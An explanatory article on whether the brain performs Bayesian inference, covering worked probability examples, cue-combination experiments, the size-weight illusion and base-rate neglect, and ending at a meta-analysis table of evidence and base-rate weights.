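# Is the brain Bayesian? Heuristics, missing hypotheses and the cost of inference

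## What the Bayesian brain hypothesis claims

The Bayesian brain hypothesis in neuroscience and cognitive science is the claim that the brain represents uncertainty as probabilities and updates them, at least approximately, by Bayes' rule. It starts from the fact that sensory input does not fully determine the state of the world. Many different solid shapes can cast the same image on the retina, a sound rarely identifies its source, and nerve cells add noise. The brain still settles on an interpretation, and that interpretation is usually good.

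Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, began as part of a theory of how rational agents should reason. Cognitive scientists only later adopted it to describe actual minds (Rescorla 2024, *Bayesianism*). They start from how an ideal reasoner should solve a problem and use that to explain what people or brains do.

### A creak on the stairs

A woman lying awake at night hears a faint creak from the stairs. She considers two explanations: only the cat is about, or someone has broken in. Break-ins are rare, so before the creak she gives the intruder a probability of 0.01 and the cat 0.99. These are her priors. An intruder would probably make the stairs creak, say with probability 0.8, whereas on a night with only the cat she would hear such a creak with probability 0.1. These are the likelihoods, the probability of the evidence if each hypothesis is true. (They need not add up to one, since they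 belong to different hypotheses.) Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the bar means "given". The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of hearing a creak, which is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.107. The posterior, the probability of an intruder given the creak, is therefore 0.008 / 0.107, or about 7.5 per cent. That is more than seven times the prior, but the cat is still about twelve times as likely as an intruder.

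If the stairs creak again, the old posterior becomes the new prior. Each creak is eight times as probable with an intruder as without. If the creaks are independent given their cause, a second raises the probability of an intruder to 39 per cent and a third raises it to 84 per cent.

The two explanations make up her hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses to which she gives some prior probability. Old timber also creaks as it cools, but she has not thought of that, so it has a prior of zero. Because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, no number of creaks will raise its probability.

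### Models with more parts

Her assumptions amount to a small generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston defines the term as a probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, which one can always split into a prior and a likelihood. She can use the model to predict what an intruder would sound like, and inference uses it in reverse to work out how likely it is that an intruder made the sound she heard.

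When a model has more than a couple of variables, it helps to draw it as a Bayesian network, a graph in which arrows show which variables depend on which and each variable has a table of probabilities. Suppose there are four yes-or-no variables: whether there is an intruder, whether the cat is prowling, whether the stairs creak, and whether the motion-sensing light in the garden is on. Arrows run from intruder and cat to the creak, and from the intruder to the light. The four variables have sixteen joint states, whose probabilities would take fifteen numbers to specify. The network needs only eight, because each variable's table covers only the variables with arrows pointing to it. The light's table, for example, leaves out the cat.

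The network also captures reasoning that the two-way comparison missed. Suppose the cat prowls on half of all nights. Without an intruder, the stairs creak with probability 0.18 if the cat prowls and 0.02 if it sleeps, which averages to the earlier 0.1. If the woman then sees the cat asleep on the bed, the probability of an intruder rises from 7.5 to 29 per cent. If she sees it trot past the door instead, the probability falls to 4 per cent. Seeing the cat changes the probability of an intruder only because the cat is another possible cause of the noise.

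Models can also have layers. A variable for whether burglars are working the street this month might sit above the intruder variable. If they are, the prior for an intruder rises to, say, 0.05, and the same single creak now raises the probability of an intruder to 30 per cent. The layer below the creak is the pattern of pressure at the eardrum, from which the brain must first work out that there was a creak. In hierarchical inference, each layer supplies the priors for the one below, and evidence from below revises the layers above.

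### From Helmholtz to active inference

Kwisthout (2018), in *What can the PGM community contribute to the 'Bayesian Brain' hypothesis?* (PGM means probabilistic graphical models), begins the history of the idea with the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, who in 1867 treated perception as an inference to the best explanation of sensory input. The physicist Edwin Jaynes suggested in 1957 that the brain might combine expectations with new information in a Bayesian way, though his paper did not appear until 1988. In psychology, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, John Anderson's 1990 work provided Bayesian models of memory, categorisation and causal learning, and many others followed after 2000.

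*The Bayesian brain* (Knill and Pouget, 2004) contains the best-known statement about the brain itself. Its "Bayesian coding hypothesis" is that the brain represents sensory information as probability distributions. Knill and Pouget based this on experiments in which human perception came close to the Bayesian optimum, but conceded that there were almost no neurophysiological data on the hypothesis.

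In predictive processing, a later theory, the brain predicts its input from a hierarchical generative model and revises the model to reduce prediction error. Kwisthout illustrates this with a spectator at a bowling alley. The bowler has already thrown three strikes, so the spectator expects many pins to fall. That expectation generates more specific ones about the throw, the path of the ball and finally the light that will reach the retina. When the ball misses, the prediction error passes back up the hierarchy and the spectator revises a belief, perhaps concluding that even good bowlers miss or that this one has hurt a wrist.

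A brain can also reduce the mismatch by changing the world. Active inference extends predictive processing to action by proposing that the brain also uses inference to choose what to do, both to reach preferred outcomes and to gain information. A body short of oxygen breathes faster to restore its preferred state. The woman in bed looks for the cat to gain information, because the answer will shift her estimate a lot either way. Friston derives both theories from his free energy principle, which holds that any system that keeps itself in order must act to minimise a measure of the discrepancy between its model and its observations.

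### Three strengths of claim

People who call the brain Bayesian may mean any of three different claims, and much of the argument about the hypothesis depends on which. The weakest, the behavioural claim, is that the behaviour of people and animals looks like the output of Bayesian inference. The inference claim is stronger and says that the brain actually solves a Bayesian problem, by some approximate method. The neural claim, the strongest, is that populations of neurons carry probabilities and combine them roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes.

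The three correspond roughly to the levels at which the vision scientist David Marr proposed in 1982 to study any information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical machinery that carries them out. A pocket calculator and an abacus that return the same sums match at the computational level but differ at the other two.

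Exact calculation is feasible only for small or specially structured models, so the method matters for the inference claim. Sampling draws a limited number of hypotheses at random, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and uses their frequencies in the sample to approximate the posterior. Variational approximation takes a simple family of distributions and adjusts its settings to find the member closest to the posterior. This method is directly linked to predictive processing. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) credits Friston with proving in 2003 that variational inference in Gaussian models of neurons can drive the correction of prediction errors.

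Gershman's textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* illustrates what the neural claim would require with a toy case. One neuron receives spikes from another, which fires at one rate when state A holds and at a different rate when B holds. If the strength of the connection is the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates, each spike adds that amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, just as each creak multiplied the odds of an intruder by eight (adding logarithms is the same as multiplying). If the resting voltage also encodes the prior, with a correction for the difference between the rates, the voltage at any moment is the logarithm of the posterior odds. Real proposals involve whole populations of neurons. The two main candidates in Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024) are codes in which spike counts fix the mean and variance of a distribution, and codes in which fluctuating activity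 amounts to a stream of samples. Rescorla finds both plausible but neither well confirmed.

### The realist and the "as if" reading

Rahnev (2019) complained in a commentary, *The Bayesian brain*, that nobody had properly defined the term. Following the philosopher Ned Block, Rahnev separated two readings. On the "as if" reading, the brain's computations look as if it contained a generative model and applied Bayes' theorem, but it need not do either. On the realist reading, the brain really represents a prior, a likelihood function and a generative model, and carries out the computations that the theorem requires. The "as if" view is usually a claim at Marr's computational level and implies nothing about the brain itself, so calling it a theory of the Bayesian *brain* is close to a contradiction. Rahnev wanted to reserve the term for the realist claim, and held that there was no direct evidence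 for that claim.

The point about evidence has some force, because behaviour close to the Bayesian optimum does not show that a brain used Bayesian steps. Other algorithms can reach the same answers. Scientific American's *Are Brains Bayesian?* compares falcons and fighter jets, which both fly very well but by different means. Block gives the example of pea plants whose roots experimenters divided between two pots with the same average nutrient level, steady in one and variable in the other. Plants have no neurons with which to represent a probability, but these grew more roots in the steady pot when conditions were rich and more in the variable pot when conditions were poor, much as they should under a theory of rational risk-taking.

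Rescorla answers that nobody has offered an explanatory Bayesian model of root growth with a stated prior and likelihood. Bayesian models of motion perception, by contrast, explain a variety of illusions with a single prior that favours slow speeds. Rescorla also argues from how quickly behaviour changes with circumstances. When people in virtual reality estimate how far they have travelled, their answers drift towards the average distance in that session, even though they get no feedback after a few training trials. A realist can say that their prior has moved to match recent experience, while someone who thinks the brain only mimics inference has no ready reason to expect that particular change. Block replies that whatever mimics a prior might also mimic a change of prior, and Rescorla asks for a model that shows how.

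This shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, because a crude rule that mixed each reading with a running average of recent ones, in fixed proportion, would also pull estimates towards the middle. Bayes' rule also predicts that the pull should strengthen as the reading gets noisier, and Gershman's chapter cites an experiment on judgements of magnitude in which briefer displays strengthened the pull. Such results count against the crude rule but do not rule out every non-Bayesian one. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, deny that the Bayesian approach is simpler or more unifying than its rivals.

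Part of the disagreement is about how much realism requires. Rescorla requires only that priors and posteriors be real mental states between input and output, which the brain realises somehow and updates approximately. This is the inference claim with the neural details left open. Realism as Rahnev describes it requires more. Friston doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He uses "as if" to express a mathematical equivalence, by which inference is an exact description of neural activity at a suitable scale.

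Scientists seem to switch between the readings. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) used three language models to rate 6,858 passages from 210 Bayesian articles on a scale from 0 (the Bayesian model is only a useful tool) to 100 (it describes a real mechanism). About two thirds of the passages fell between 11 and 27, a band labelled "weak realist" although it lies well towards the tool end. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39 and those on higher cognition averaged 30, but most articles had passages in at least four of the seven bands. The exact figures deserve some caution because a single expert supplied the reference ratings, but the spread within articles supports Rahnev's complaint.

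### Where the objections fall

People's judgements often depart from Bayes' rule, which counts most directly against the behavioural claim. The inference claim may still be true because, as Rescorla points out, a person's visual system may follow the rule where the person does not, and an approximate method of inference will make errors of its own. The appeal to approximation is strongest when the method can be used to predict which errors people make.

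A Bayesian learner can only weigh hypotheses it already has, so something other than Bayes' rule would have to supply new ones. This threatens the inference claim, at least as a full account of learning. The neural claim has the same problem. Rahnev observes that a realist Bayesian brain must already know the set of possible stimuli and how each produces the brain's responses, but a real brain has to learn both.

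Inference over many interdependent variables requires too much computation once models reach moderate size, especially when the learner must also choose what to do or test. This is a problem for both the inference claim and the neural claim. A neuron that responds to a tilted bar also responds to contrast, lighting and attention, and in Rahnev's view averaging over every combination of such influences is often more than a real brain could do. Approximation does not necessarily help, since Kwisthout notes that approximate inference is also intractable in general, meaning that no known method handles every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. For large enough models this also threatens the behavioural claim, because a brain that cannot approximate the posterior by any method cannot reliably act as if it had.

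## Combining sight and touch: the evidence in favour

The Bayesian brain hypothesis is better supported in perception than in verbal reasoning about probabilities, where people often make mistakes. Its strongest support comes from experiments on cue combination, in which two sources of information bear on the same property of an object. For example, someone picking up a book can judge its thickness by eye and by the gap between finger and thumb. Ernst (2006) gives two reasons to use both senses: one can stand in when the other fails, and an estimate that draws on both can be more reliable than either alone. Whether the combined estimate is more reliable depends on how much weight each sense gets.

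### The weighting rule

Suppose that sight gives an estimate x_V of an object's height and touch gives an estimate x_H (H for haptic, the technical word for active touch). Each is right on average, but independent noise scatters them around the true height with variances σ_V² and σ_H². A weighted average of the two is

w·x_V + (1 − w)·x_H

and its variance is

w²σ_V² + (1 − w)²σ_H²

The best weight is the one that makes this variance smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ_V² = (1 − w)σ_H², and therefore

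w = σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²) = (1/σ_V²) / (1/σ_V² + 1/σ_H²)

Each sense's estimate should have a weight proportional to the reciprocal of its variance. With these weights, the variance of the combined estimate is σ_V²σ_H² / (σ_V² + σ_H²), which is lower than the variance of either sense alone.

If the standard deviations are 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the variances are 1 and 4, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. An object that looks 56 mm tall and feels 51 mm tall is most likely about 55 mm tall. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm. A plain average of the two senses would have a standard deviation of about 1.12 mm, which is worse than sight alone. In this example, adding touch helps only if sight's weight is between 0.6 and 1, so a brain that ignored reliability could easily be less precise using both senses than using sight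 alone.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if the noise follows a bell curve and the prior is flat, so every height is equally probable beforehand. The posterior is then proportional to the product of the two likelihoods. Multiplying two bell curves produces a narrower one, with its peak at the weighted average. A bell-shaped prior would enter the product like a third sense and pull the estimate towards the expected height.

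### Judging the height of a ridge

In 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Their observers judged the height of a raised bar about 55 mm tall. They felt the bar between finger and thumb through two force-feedback devices, with the hand out of sight. They saw it through stereo glasses as a pattern of dots. To make sight less reliable, Ernst and Banks shifted the dots randomly in depth, over a range equal to 0, 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the 3 cm step between the bar and the background.

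They began by measuring each sense separately. An observer saw or felt two bars for a second each and reported which was taller. The threshold was the difference in height at which the observer picked the taller bar 84 per cent of the time. For touch it was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height, or just under 5 mm. For sight it rose from 4 per cent without noise to 20 per cent with the most noise. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so these figures determine how much weight observers should give each sense when they use both. The weight given to sight should fall from about 0.82 without noise to about 0.15 with the most noise.

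The observers then saw and felt the bars at the same time. In each pair, one bar's seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm, while the other was an ordinary bar whose heights agreed. The weights can be calculated from the height at which the ordinary bar seemed equal to the conflicting one. If a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems to match an ordinary bar of 57 mm, sight's weight is 5/6. Sight's weight and the observers' precision both fell as the noise rose, close to the predictions. No observer noticed the conflicts or had feedback from which to learn the right weights. The noise level also changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have adjusted the weights within the second that each bar was present.

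The gain in precision is a weaker test when noise is very low or very high than when it is moderate. Without noise, the rule predicts a threshold of about 3.6 per cent with both senses, against 4 per cent for sight alone, so a brain that relied only on its better sense would do almost as well. The predicted gain is greatest, at 29 per cent, when the two senses are equally precise. The weights are stronger evidence, because they shifted gradually from sight towards touch as noise increased.

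The rule also makes sense of an older finding. When people grasped a square while viewing it through a lens that made it look rectangular, they perceived the shape almost entirely as it looked. Psychologists called this visual capture and took it as a sign that vision dominates touch. Ernst and Banks could produce nearly the same effect with a clear picture, but they could also make touch nearly dominate by adding noise to the picture.

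Their experiment had only four observers, and the conflicts never exceeded 11 per cent of the bar's height. Ernst and Banks noted that the brain may discount one of the senses when the conflict is larger. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* cites eight later studies in which people gave too much weight to one cue. The experiment also doesn't show that the brain calculates variances. If one population of neurons responds to the seen height and another to the felt height, multiplying their responses point by point would produce a peak closer to that of the population with the sharper response. This would produce the right weights without any neuron representing them.

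### Expectations in the mouse brain

A flat prior leaves out the part of Bayes' rule that combines evidence with expectation. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, looked for expectations in brain recordings by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on one standard task and pool the data. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre. After the first 90 trials, the probability that the pattern will appear on the right alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 in blocks of 20 to 100 trials, with no signal to the mouse when it changes. On about a ninth of trials the pattern has zero contrast, so the mouse can't see it and only expectation can help.

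On those trials the 139 mice were right 58.7 per cent of the time. The researchers compared them with a simulated observer that makes the best possible estimate of the current odds from the patterns so far, then chooses each side in proportion to those odds. It would have been right 61.1 per cent of the time.

Findling and colleagues then tried to decode this best estimate from neural activity in the half-second before the pattern appeared. They succeeded in 73 of 242 brain regions, or about 30 per cent. The share fell to 24 per cent when they added imaging data and applied a stricter statistical test. The regions ranged from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye, to areas that control movement. Recordings and the odds both drift slowly, so they can match by accident. To guard against this, the researchers also used the same recordings to try to decode the odds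 in simulated sessions that the mouse had never experienced, and counted a region only if it did better on the real session. The animals' posture and eye position did not fully explain the signal.

This is good evidence that expectations reach even the early stages of vision, as they would if the brain performed inference throughout rather than adding the prior only at the moment of decision. It is weaker evidence that mice compute the prior by Bayes' rule. An average of the mouse's recent choices, in which each choice counts for less and less over five or six trials, predicted behaviour and matched neural activity better than the ideal estimate did. A Bayesian observer would not use this average, because it moves towards the wrong side after a wrong choice, even though the mouse can infer from the missing reward where the pattern really was. The mice also shifted their expectations during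 the first 90 trials, when both sides were equally probable. Still, at the typical mouse's rate of forgetting, the average yields only 1.9 per cent fewer correct responses than the ideal estimate.

So something in the mouse brain acts as a prior, since it predicts the animal's choices and matters most when the visual evidence is weakest. It is still unclear whether neurons represent it as a probability. Findling and colleagues found that a weighted sum of neural activity could recover the log odds, as one theory of neural coding requires, but a prior over two sides is too simple to rule out other theories. How widely the signal spreads across the brain may also depend on the task. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) trained mice to tell tones apart while one choice earned a larger reward than the other.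 They found that the auditory cortex carried information about the sound regardless of which reward the mouse expected. Expecting a larger reward is different from expecting a particular stimulus, though, so the two results do not directly conflict.

### The size–weight illusion

If a person lifts two objects of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. *Size, weight, and expectations* describes more than 130 years of research on this effect, which occurs even when people lift the objects by strings and pulleys.

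 It persists when they know that the weights are equal.

The illusion is the reverse of what the weighting rule predicts. Suppose one box has twice the volume of another and seems to be made of the same material. Experience suggests that it should weigh twice as much, but signals from the hands indicate that the weights are equal. If expectation counts for 20 per cent of the estimate and the hands for 80 per cent, averaging on a logarithmic scale should make the larger box feel about 15 per cent heavier. People instead judge it to be lighter. Because their judgements move away from the obvious prior, some researchers call the illusion "anti-Bayesian".

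Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, replied that the obvious prior leaves out density. In their model, the brain considers three hypotheses: the objects are equally dense, the smaller is denser, or the larger is denser. They set the prior probabilities by hand at 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If the objects were equally dense, the larger should be heavier, and if the larger were denser, it should be heavier still. Equal weights fit neither hypothesis well, so the hypothesis that the smaller object is denser gains influence once the person lifts the pair. In the model, this hypothesis also implies that the smaller object is probably heavier, which pulls the estimate towards the illusion.

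Two findings make it less likely that Peters and colleagues simply chose these priors to get the right answer. The illusion appears in their model over a wide range of settings, and a new prediction was largely borne out. They told 30 people that the smaller of two cubes was denser, without saying by how much, and asked them to guess the relative weights by eye. On a later day the same people lifted the cubes. Those who had expected the smaller cube to be much heavier also tended to feel a stronger illusion, and the correlation was significant for five of the six pairs of sizes. This is some independent evidence about the prior, but people who like to give extreme numbers might do so on both days, which would produce the same correlation.

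Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, objects that nothing outside the model justifies the three categories. Bays keeps the obvious prior, that larger objects are heavier, but changes the likelihood. In this model, the senses devote most of their resources to common stimuli, a principle called efficient coding, so they distinguish more finely between weights that are usual for an object's size than between unusual ones. A noisy signal is therefore compatible with a wider range of weights on the unusual side, which shifts the posterior mean in that direction.

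In symbols, let m be the logarithm of an object's weight, v the logarithm of its volume and D the smallest difference in m that a person can detect. The model assumes that

D ∝ 1 / p(m | v) and bias ∝ d(D²)/dm

If p(m | v) is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, D² is proportional to exp((m − μ)²/s²). The slope of D² is positive when m is above μ and negative when m is below it. An object that is heavy for its size therefore feels heavier than it is, and one that is light for its size feels lighter than it is. When two objects of different sizes weigh the same, the small one is heavy for its size and the large one is light for its size, so the small one feels heavier.

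Bays fitted this model to the lifting data of Peters and colleagues. The model reproduced much of the variability in people's judgements and the stronger illusion for heavier objects, which their model had missed. The fitted prior was less convincing, because it was almost nine times as broad as the spread of weights in a sample of everyday objects. The standard deviation of the logarithm of weight for a given volume was 0.361 in the sample, while the median value fitted to the participants was 3.22. Bays suggests that the sample may be unrepresentative, that people may have only weak expectations about unfamiliar objects, or that they may misjudge volume by eye.

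Both explanations had been tested only on pairs of equal weight. In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) had 30 people lift 105 different pairs of cubes that varied in size, weight and density in small steps. When they fitted the three-hypothesis model to the results, it explained only 41 per cent of the variance in the biases. The best fit gave equal density a prior probability near zero, whereas Peters and colleagues had set it at 0.8. Bays's model captured the average bias for each cube reasonably well, but it could not explain why a cube's apparent weight depended on the cube in the other hand.

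Pisu and colleagues also built an efficient-coding model with a flexible prior over the relative size and weight of each pair. It closely matched the perceived weight ratios but wrongly predicted how much judgements would vary. People's judgements were most consistent when the two cubes weighed about the same, whereas in the model, consistency depended mainly on relative size. Pisu and colleagues conclude that none of the Bayesian models they tested accounts for the data, and remark that a complex enough prior can explain any pattern of bias. Their own formula fits slightly better with fewer parameters, but it describes how people judge weight without explaining why.

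### Are the priors chosen after the fact?

The illusion is one of many cases in which perception falls short of the optimum. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (2018), a review by Rahnev and Denison, sorts these departures into eight classes, including poorly placed criteria for choosing between responses, bad trade-offs between speed and accuracy, and misplaced confidence. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose between several options, and found that most of the information in the sensory signal was lost before it reached the decision.

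A Bayesian can accommodate many such results by changing the prior, the noise or the method of approximation. Critics have long regarded this as a fault. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) reports that Jones and Love argued in 2011 that Bayesian models have too few constraints and often neglect mechanism, and that Bowers and Davis warned in 2012 that many rely on fitting parameters after the fact instead of making risky predictions. Mangalam goes further and calls the hypothesis a myth, a metaphor that has survived despite never becoming a mechanism. When the data disagree, its defenders can also retreat to the "as if" reading or move to another level of analysis.

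Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied in 2012 that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. The second point is a good one, because we can't tell much from a poor fit about whether to abandon a theory until we know how well its rivals do. In weight perception, however, Pisu and colleagues have now proposed an alternative that does better, although it is only a descriptive formula.

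Mangalam's charge is that researchers in this field typically infer priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they want to explain. It also fits some cases much better than others, and it does not fit the experiment by Ernst and Banks, which is one of Mangalam's examples. Ernst and Banks measured the variances in trials with one sense and used them to predict behaviour in trials with two, with a flat prior and no parameters left to adjust. The prediction would have failed if the observers had relied on sight at every noise level.

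The work on the size–weight illusion gives the critics stronger support. Researchers have used three different priors to explain one effect, and two of them changed greatly when fitted to data. Yet each model was specific enough to fail, and researchers sympathetic to the Bayesian approach did much of the work of showing this. The general claim that some Bayesian model will fit has not yet been at risk of refutation. Mangalam lists results that should count against that claim, including persistent departures from the optimum when the experimenter controls both priors and likelihoods, provided that noise, heuristics and approximation cannot explain them. That condition leaves the claim with most of its flexibility. The mice in the wheel-turning task departed from the ideal in this way, but their behaviour would not count against the claim because a running average of choices is a heuristic.

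Rahnev and Denison would rather researchers stopped asking whether behaviour is optimal. They want researchers to build detailed models of the observer, including the sources of error, and test each model across many tasks. A prior that fits one illusion then has to fit other judgements by the same person, and changing it to fit one result may worsen its fit to another.

### Measuring the prior

The best way to guard against a convenient prior is to measure the prior separately. Experimenters can impose one, as in the mouse task, but they must then check what the animals have learned, because the mice did not adopt the true odds. Experimenters can also measure the environment. The sample of everyday objects showed how broad Bays's fitted prior was, though the sample may not match what a given person has lifted over a lifetime.

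Bays proposes measuring each person's prior before any lifting, by asking observers to estimate the weights of objects by sight alone and report how uncertain they are. The model predicts a weaker illusion in people with broader priors, other things being equal. If their stated expectations were as narrow as the spread among everyday objects, the broad prior that fits the lifting data would be wrong, and the illusion would have to be explained within the model without it.

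## The taxi problem: prior odds and evidence in human judgement

People weigh sight against touch roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but they do much worse when they are given a similar problem in words. The best-known example is the taxi problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in 1972. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness in similar light and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

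The sum is easiest in odds, the probability of blue divided by the probability of green. The prior odds are 15/85. The witness says "blue" with probability 0.8 if the cab was blue and 0.2 if it was green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are the product:

(15/85) × (0.8/0.2) = 12/17

The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12/29, or about 41 per cent. The cab was probably green, because green cabs are so common that the witness's mistakes about them outnumber his correct reports of blue ones.

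In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, Bar-Hillel (1977) gave such problems mainly to applicants to the Hebrew University, who had good reason to try because the problems were in their entrance exams. The median answer to the taxi problem was 80 per cent, and 36 per cent of people gave exactly that figure. Only about 10 per cent gave an answer close to 41. An answer of 80 per cent ignores how many cabs each company runs. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, the base rate being how common something is in the population before the particular case is considered. Researchers have swapped the colours, described the witness first, lowered his accuracy to 60 per cent, and replaced the figures with phrases such as "most of the cabs". In every version that Bar-Hillel lists, the typical answer depended only on the witness's accuracy.

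### Why people leave out the base rate

The witness is right 41 per cent of the time when he reports blue and 96 per cent of the time when he reports green. The 80 per cent figure is his average accuracy over all cabs, so it isn't the probability that he is right this time, though it is tempting to use it that way.

If that argument fully explained people's answers to the taxi problem, they should do better on a problem with no witness. Bar-Hillel told 37 people that 80 per cent of young adults were married and 20 per cent single, and that the suicide rate was three times as high among single people. They then estimated what share of the young adults who died by suicide were single. The correct answer is 43 per cent, but the median response was 75 per cent, which would be right if the two groups were equally large. Only six people answered between 30 and 50 per cent.

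In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky found a way to measure neglect of base rates without knowing the likelihoods. They gave two groups the same sketch of a man who enjoys carpentry and mathematical puzzles. One group was told that the sketch came from a pile describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that the pile described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out, so their odds that he is an engineer should differ by a factor of (70/30)/(30/70), or 5.4. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that the average answers over this and four similar sketches were 55 and 50 per cent, which makes the odds differ by a factor of only 1.2. With no sketch, people gave the base rate, so they understood it but largely ignored it when they had a description.

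Kahneman and Tversky explained this by the representativeness heuristic. People judge how closely the man resembles a typical engineer, and the resemblance does not depend on how many engineers there are. Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Associative learning and representativeness*, try to derive this habit from how memory works. In their account, people judge a hypothesis less likely if it could easily have occurred with different evidence, although evidence that did not turn up is irrelevant.

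Resemblance doesn't obviously explain the taxi problem, where there is no personality to compare with a stereotype. Bar-Hillel proposed that people rank information by how relevant it seems to the case, let the most relevant item dominate, and combine items only when they seem equally relevant. There is good support for this. In a study by Lyon and Slovic, half the participants endorsed the argument that only the witness mattered, even though the correct argument was one of the options. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the base rate to say that one company's cabs were involved in 85 per cent of the city's accidents, far fewer people ignored it, presumably because it now seemed relevant to what caused the accident. Most people also stopped ignoring the base rate when the witness had not seen the cab but had heard an intercom in it. In that version, 80 per cent of one company's cabs and 20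 per cent of the other's had intercoms.

The arithmetic is the same in all these versions, so people can combine a base rate with other evidence. Much of the error seems to occur earlier, when they decide what belongs in the problem. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank wrote in 1988 that the central question had become when and why people neglect base rates, rather than whether they do.

### Too little from the evidence

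In the 1960s, before this work, the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues had found what looks like the opposite error, in which people revise their estimates too little when they see evidence. In one example, two bags hold millions of poker chips. One is 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, so the probability of the mostly red bag is 97 per cent. Edwards reported that most people say 80 per cent or 70 per cent, which would be the right answer after only one red chip.

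This reluctance to move far enough became known as conservatism. It arises partly because people attend to the proportion of red chips, while the correct probability depends on the surplus of red over blue. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked people about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked X and the other with one third. They described samples of 6, 12 and 60 cards, each with two thirds marked X. The correct probabilities that the sample came from the first deck are 80, 94 and 99.9999 per cent, but the median answers were 68, 70 and 70. In later experiments sample size had some influence, though still too little.

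People may also dislike giving answers close to certainty. Benjamin thinks this contributes but cannot be the full explanation, because confidence differs between problems that have the same correct answer. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky, samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17 each had three more of one outcome than the other, so the correct answer was 77 per cent every time. People were less confident when the sample was larger.

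Practice does not seem to teach the rule either. Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But on a new problem that untrained people tend to get right, the same people overshot, apparently because they had learned to give bigger numbers.

### One equation for both errors

Neglecting the base rate and making too little of the evidence can seem to be contradictory faults, since the first gives evidence too much influence and the second too little. They fit together in one equation:

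log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Bayes' rule requires c = d = 1. If c is below 1, the person under-uses the evidence, and if d is below 1, the person under-uses the base rate. Both can be below 1 at once.

With Edwards's bags the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and d has no effect. An answer of 70 per cent then gives c = 0.25, and an answer of 80 per cent gives c = 0.41. For the engineers and lawyers, comparing the two groups cancels the likelihoods and gives a d of about 0.12. In the taxi problem, someone with c = 1 and d = 0 would answer 80 per cent, but so would someone with c = 1.75 and d = 0.6. A single answer is therefore not enough to determine both weights, and an experimenter has to vary the base rate and the evidence independently.

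The economist David Grether did so in 1980 in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, the source of the equation. Participants saw six draws from one of two sources and guessed which source it was. A certain kind of ball came up with probability 2/3 from source A and 1/2 from source B, and the prior probability of A was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3. If four of the six draws are of that kind and the prior for A is 1/3, the sample matches A's proportion exactly, but the posterior probability of A is only 41 per cent, coincidentally the same as in the taxi problem. Someone who judges by resemblance will therefore choose A, even though Bayes' rule favours B.

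Grether found that inexperienced or unpaid participants gave the base rate too little weight, as the psychologists had predicted, while the evidence on experienced, paid participants was less clear. His coefficients do not translate directly into c and d, because he recorded guesses rather than probabilities. In his later experiments, reported in *Testing Bayes rule and the representativeness heuristic* (1992), most people behaved reasonably with or without payment, but nonsensical answers were three times as common without it.

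For numerical estimates of both weights, the best source is Benjamin's meta-analysis of 16 papers that used bags, chips and similar devices.

| Experiments | c (evidence) | d (base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| All, one draw only | 0.70 | not estimated |
| Paid, one draw only | 0.86 | not estimated |

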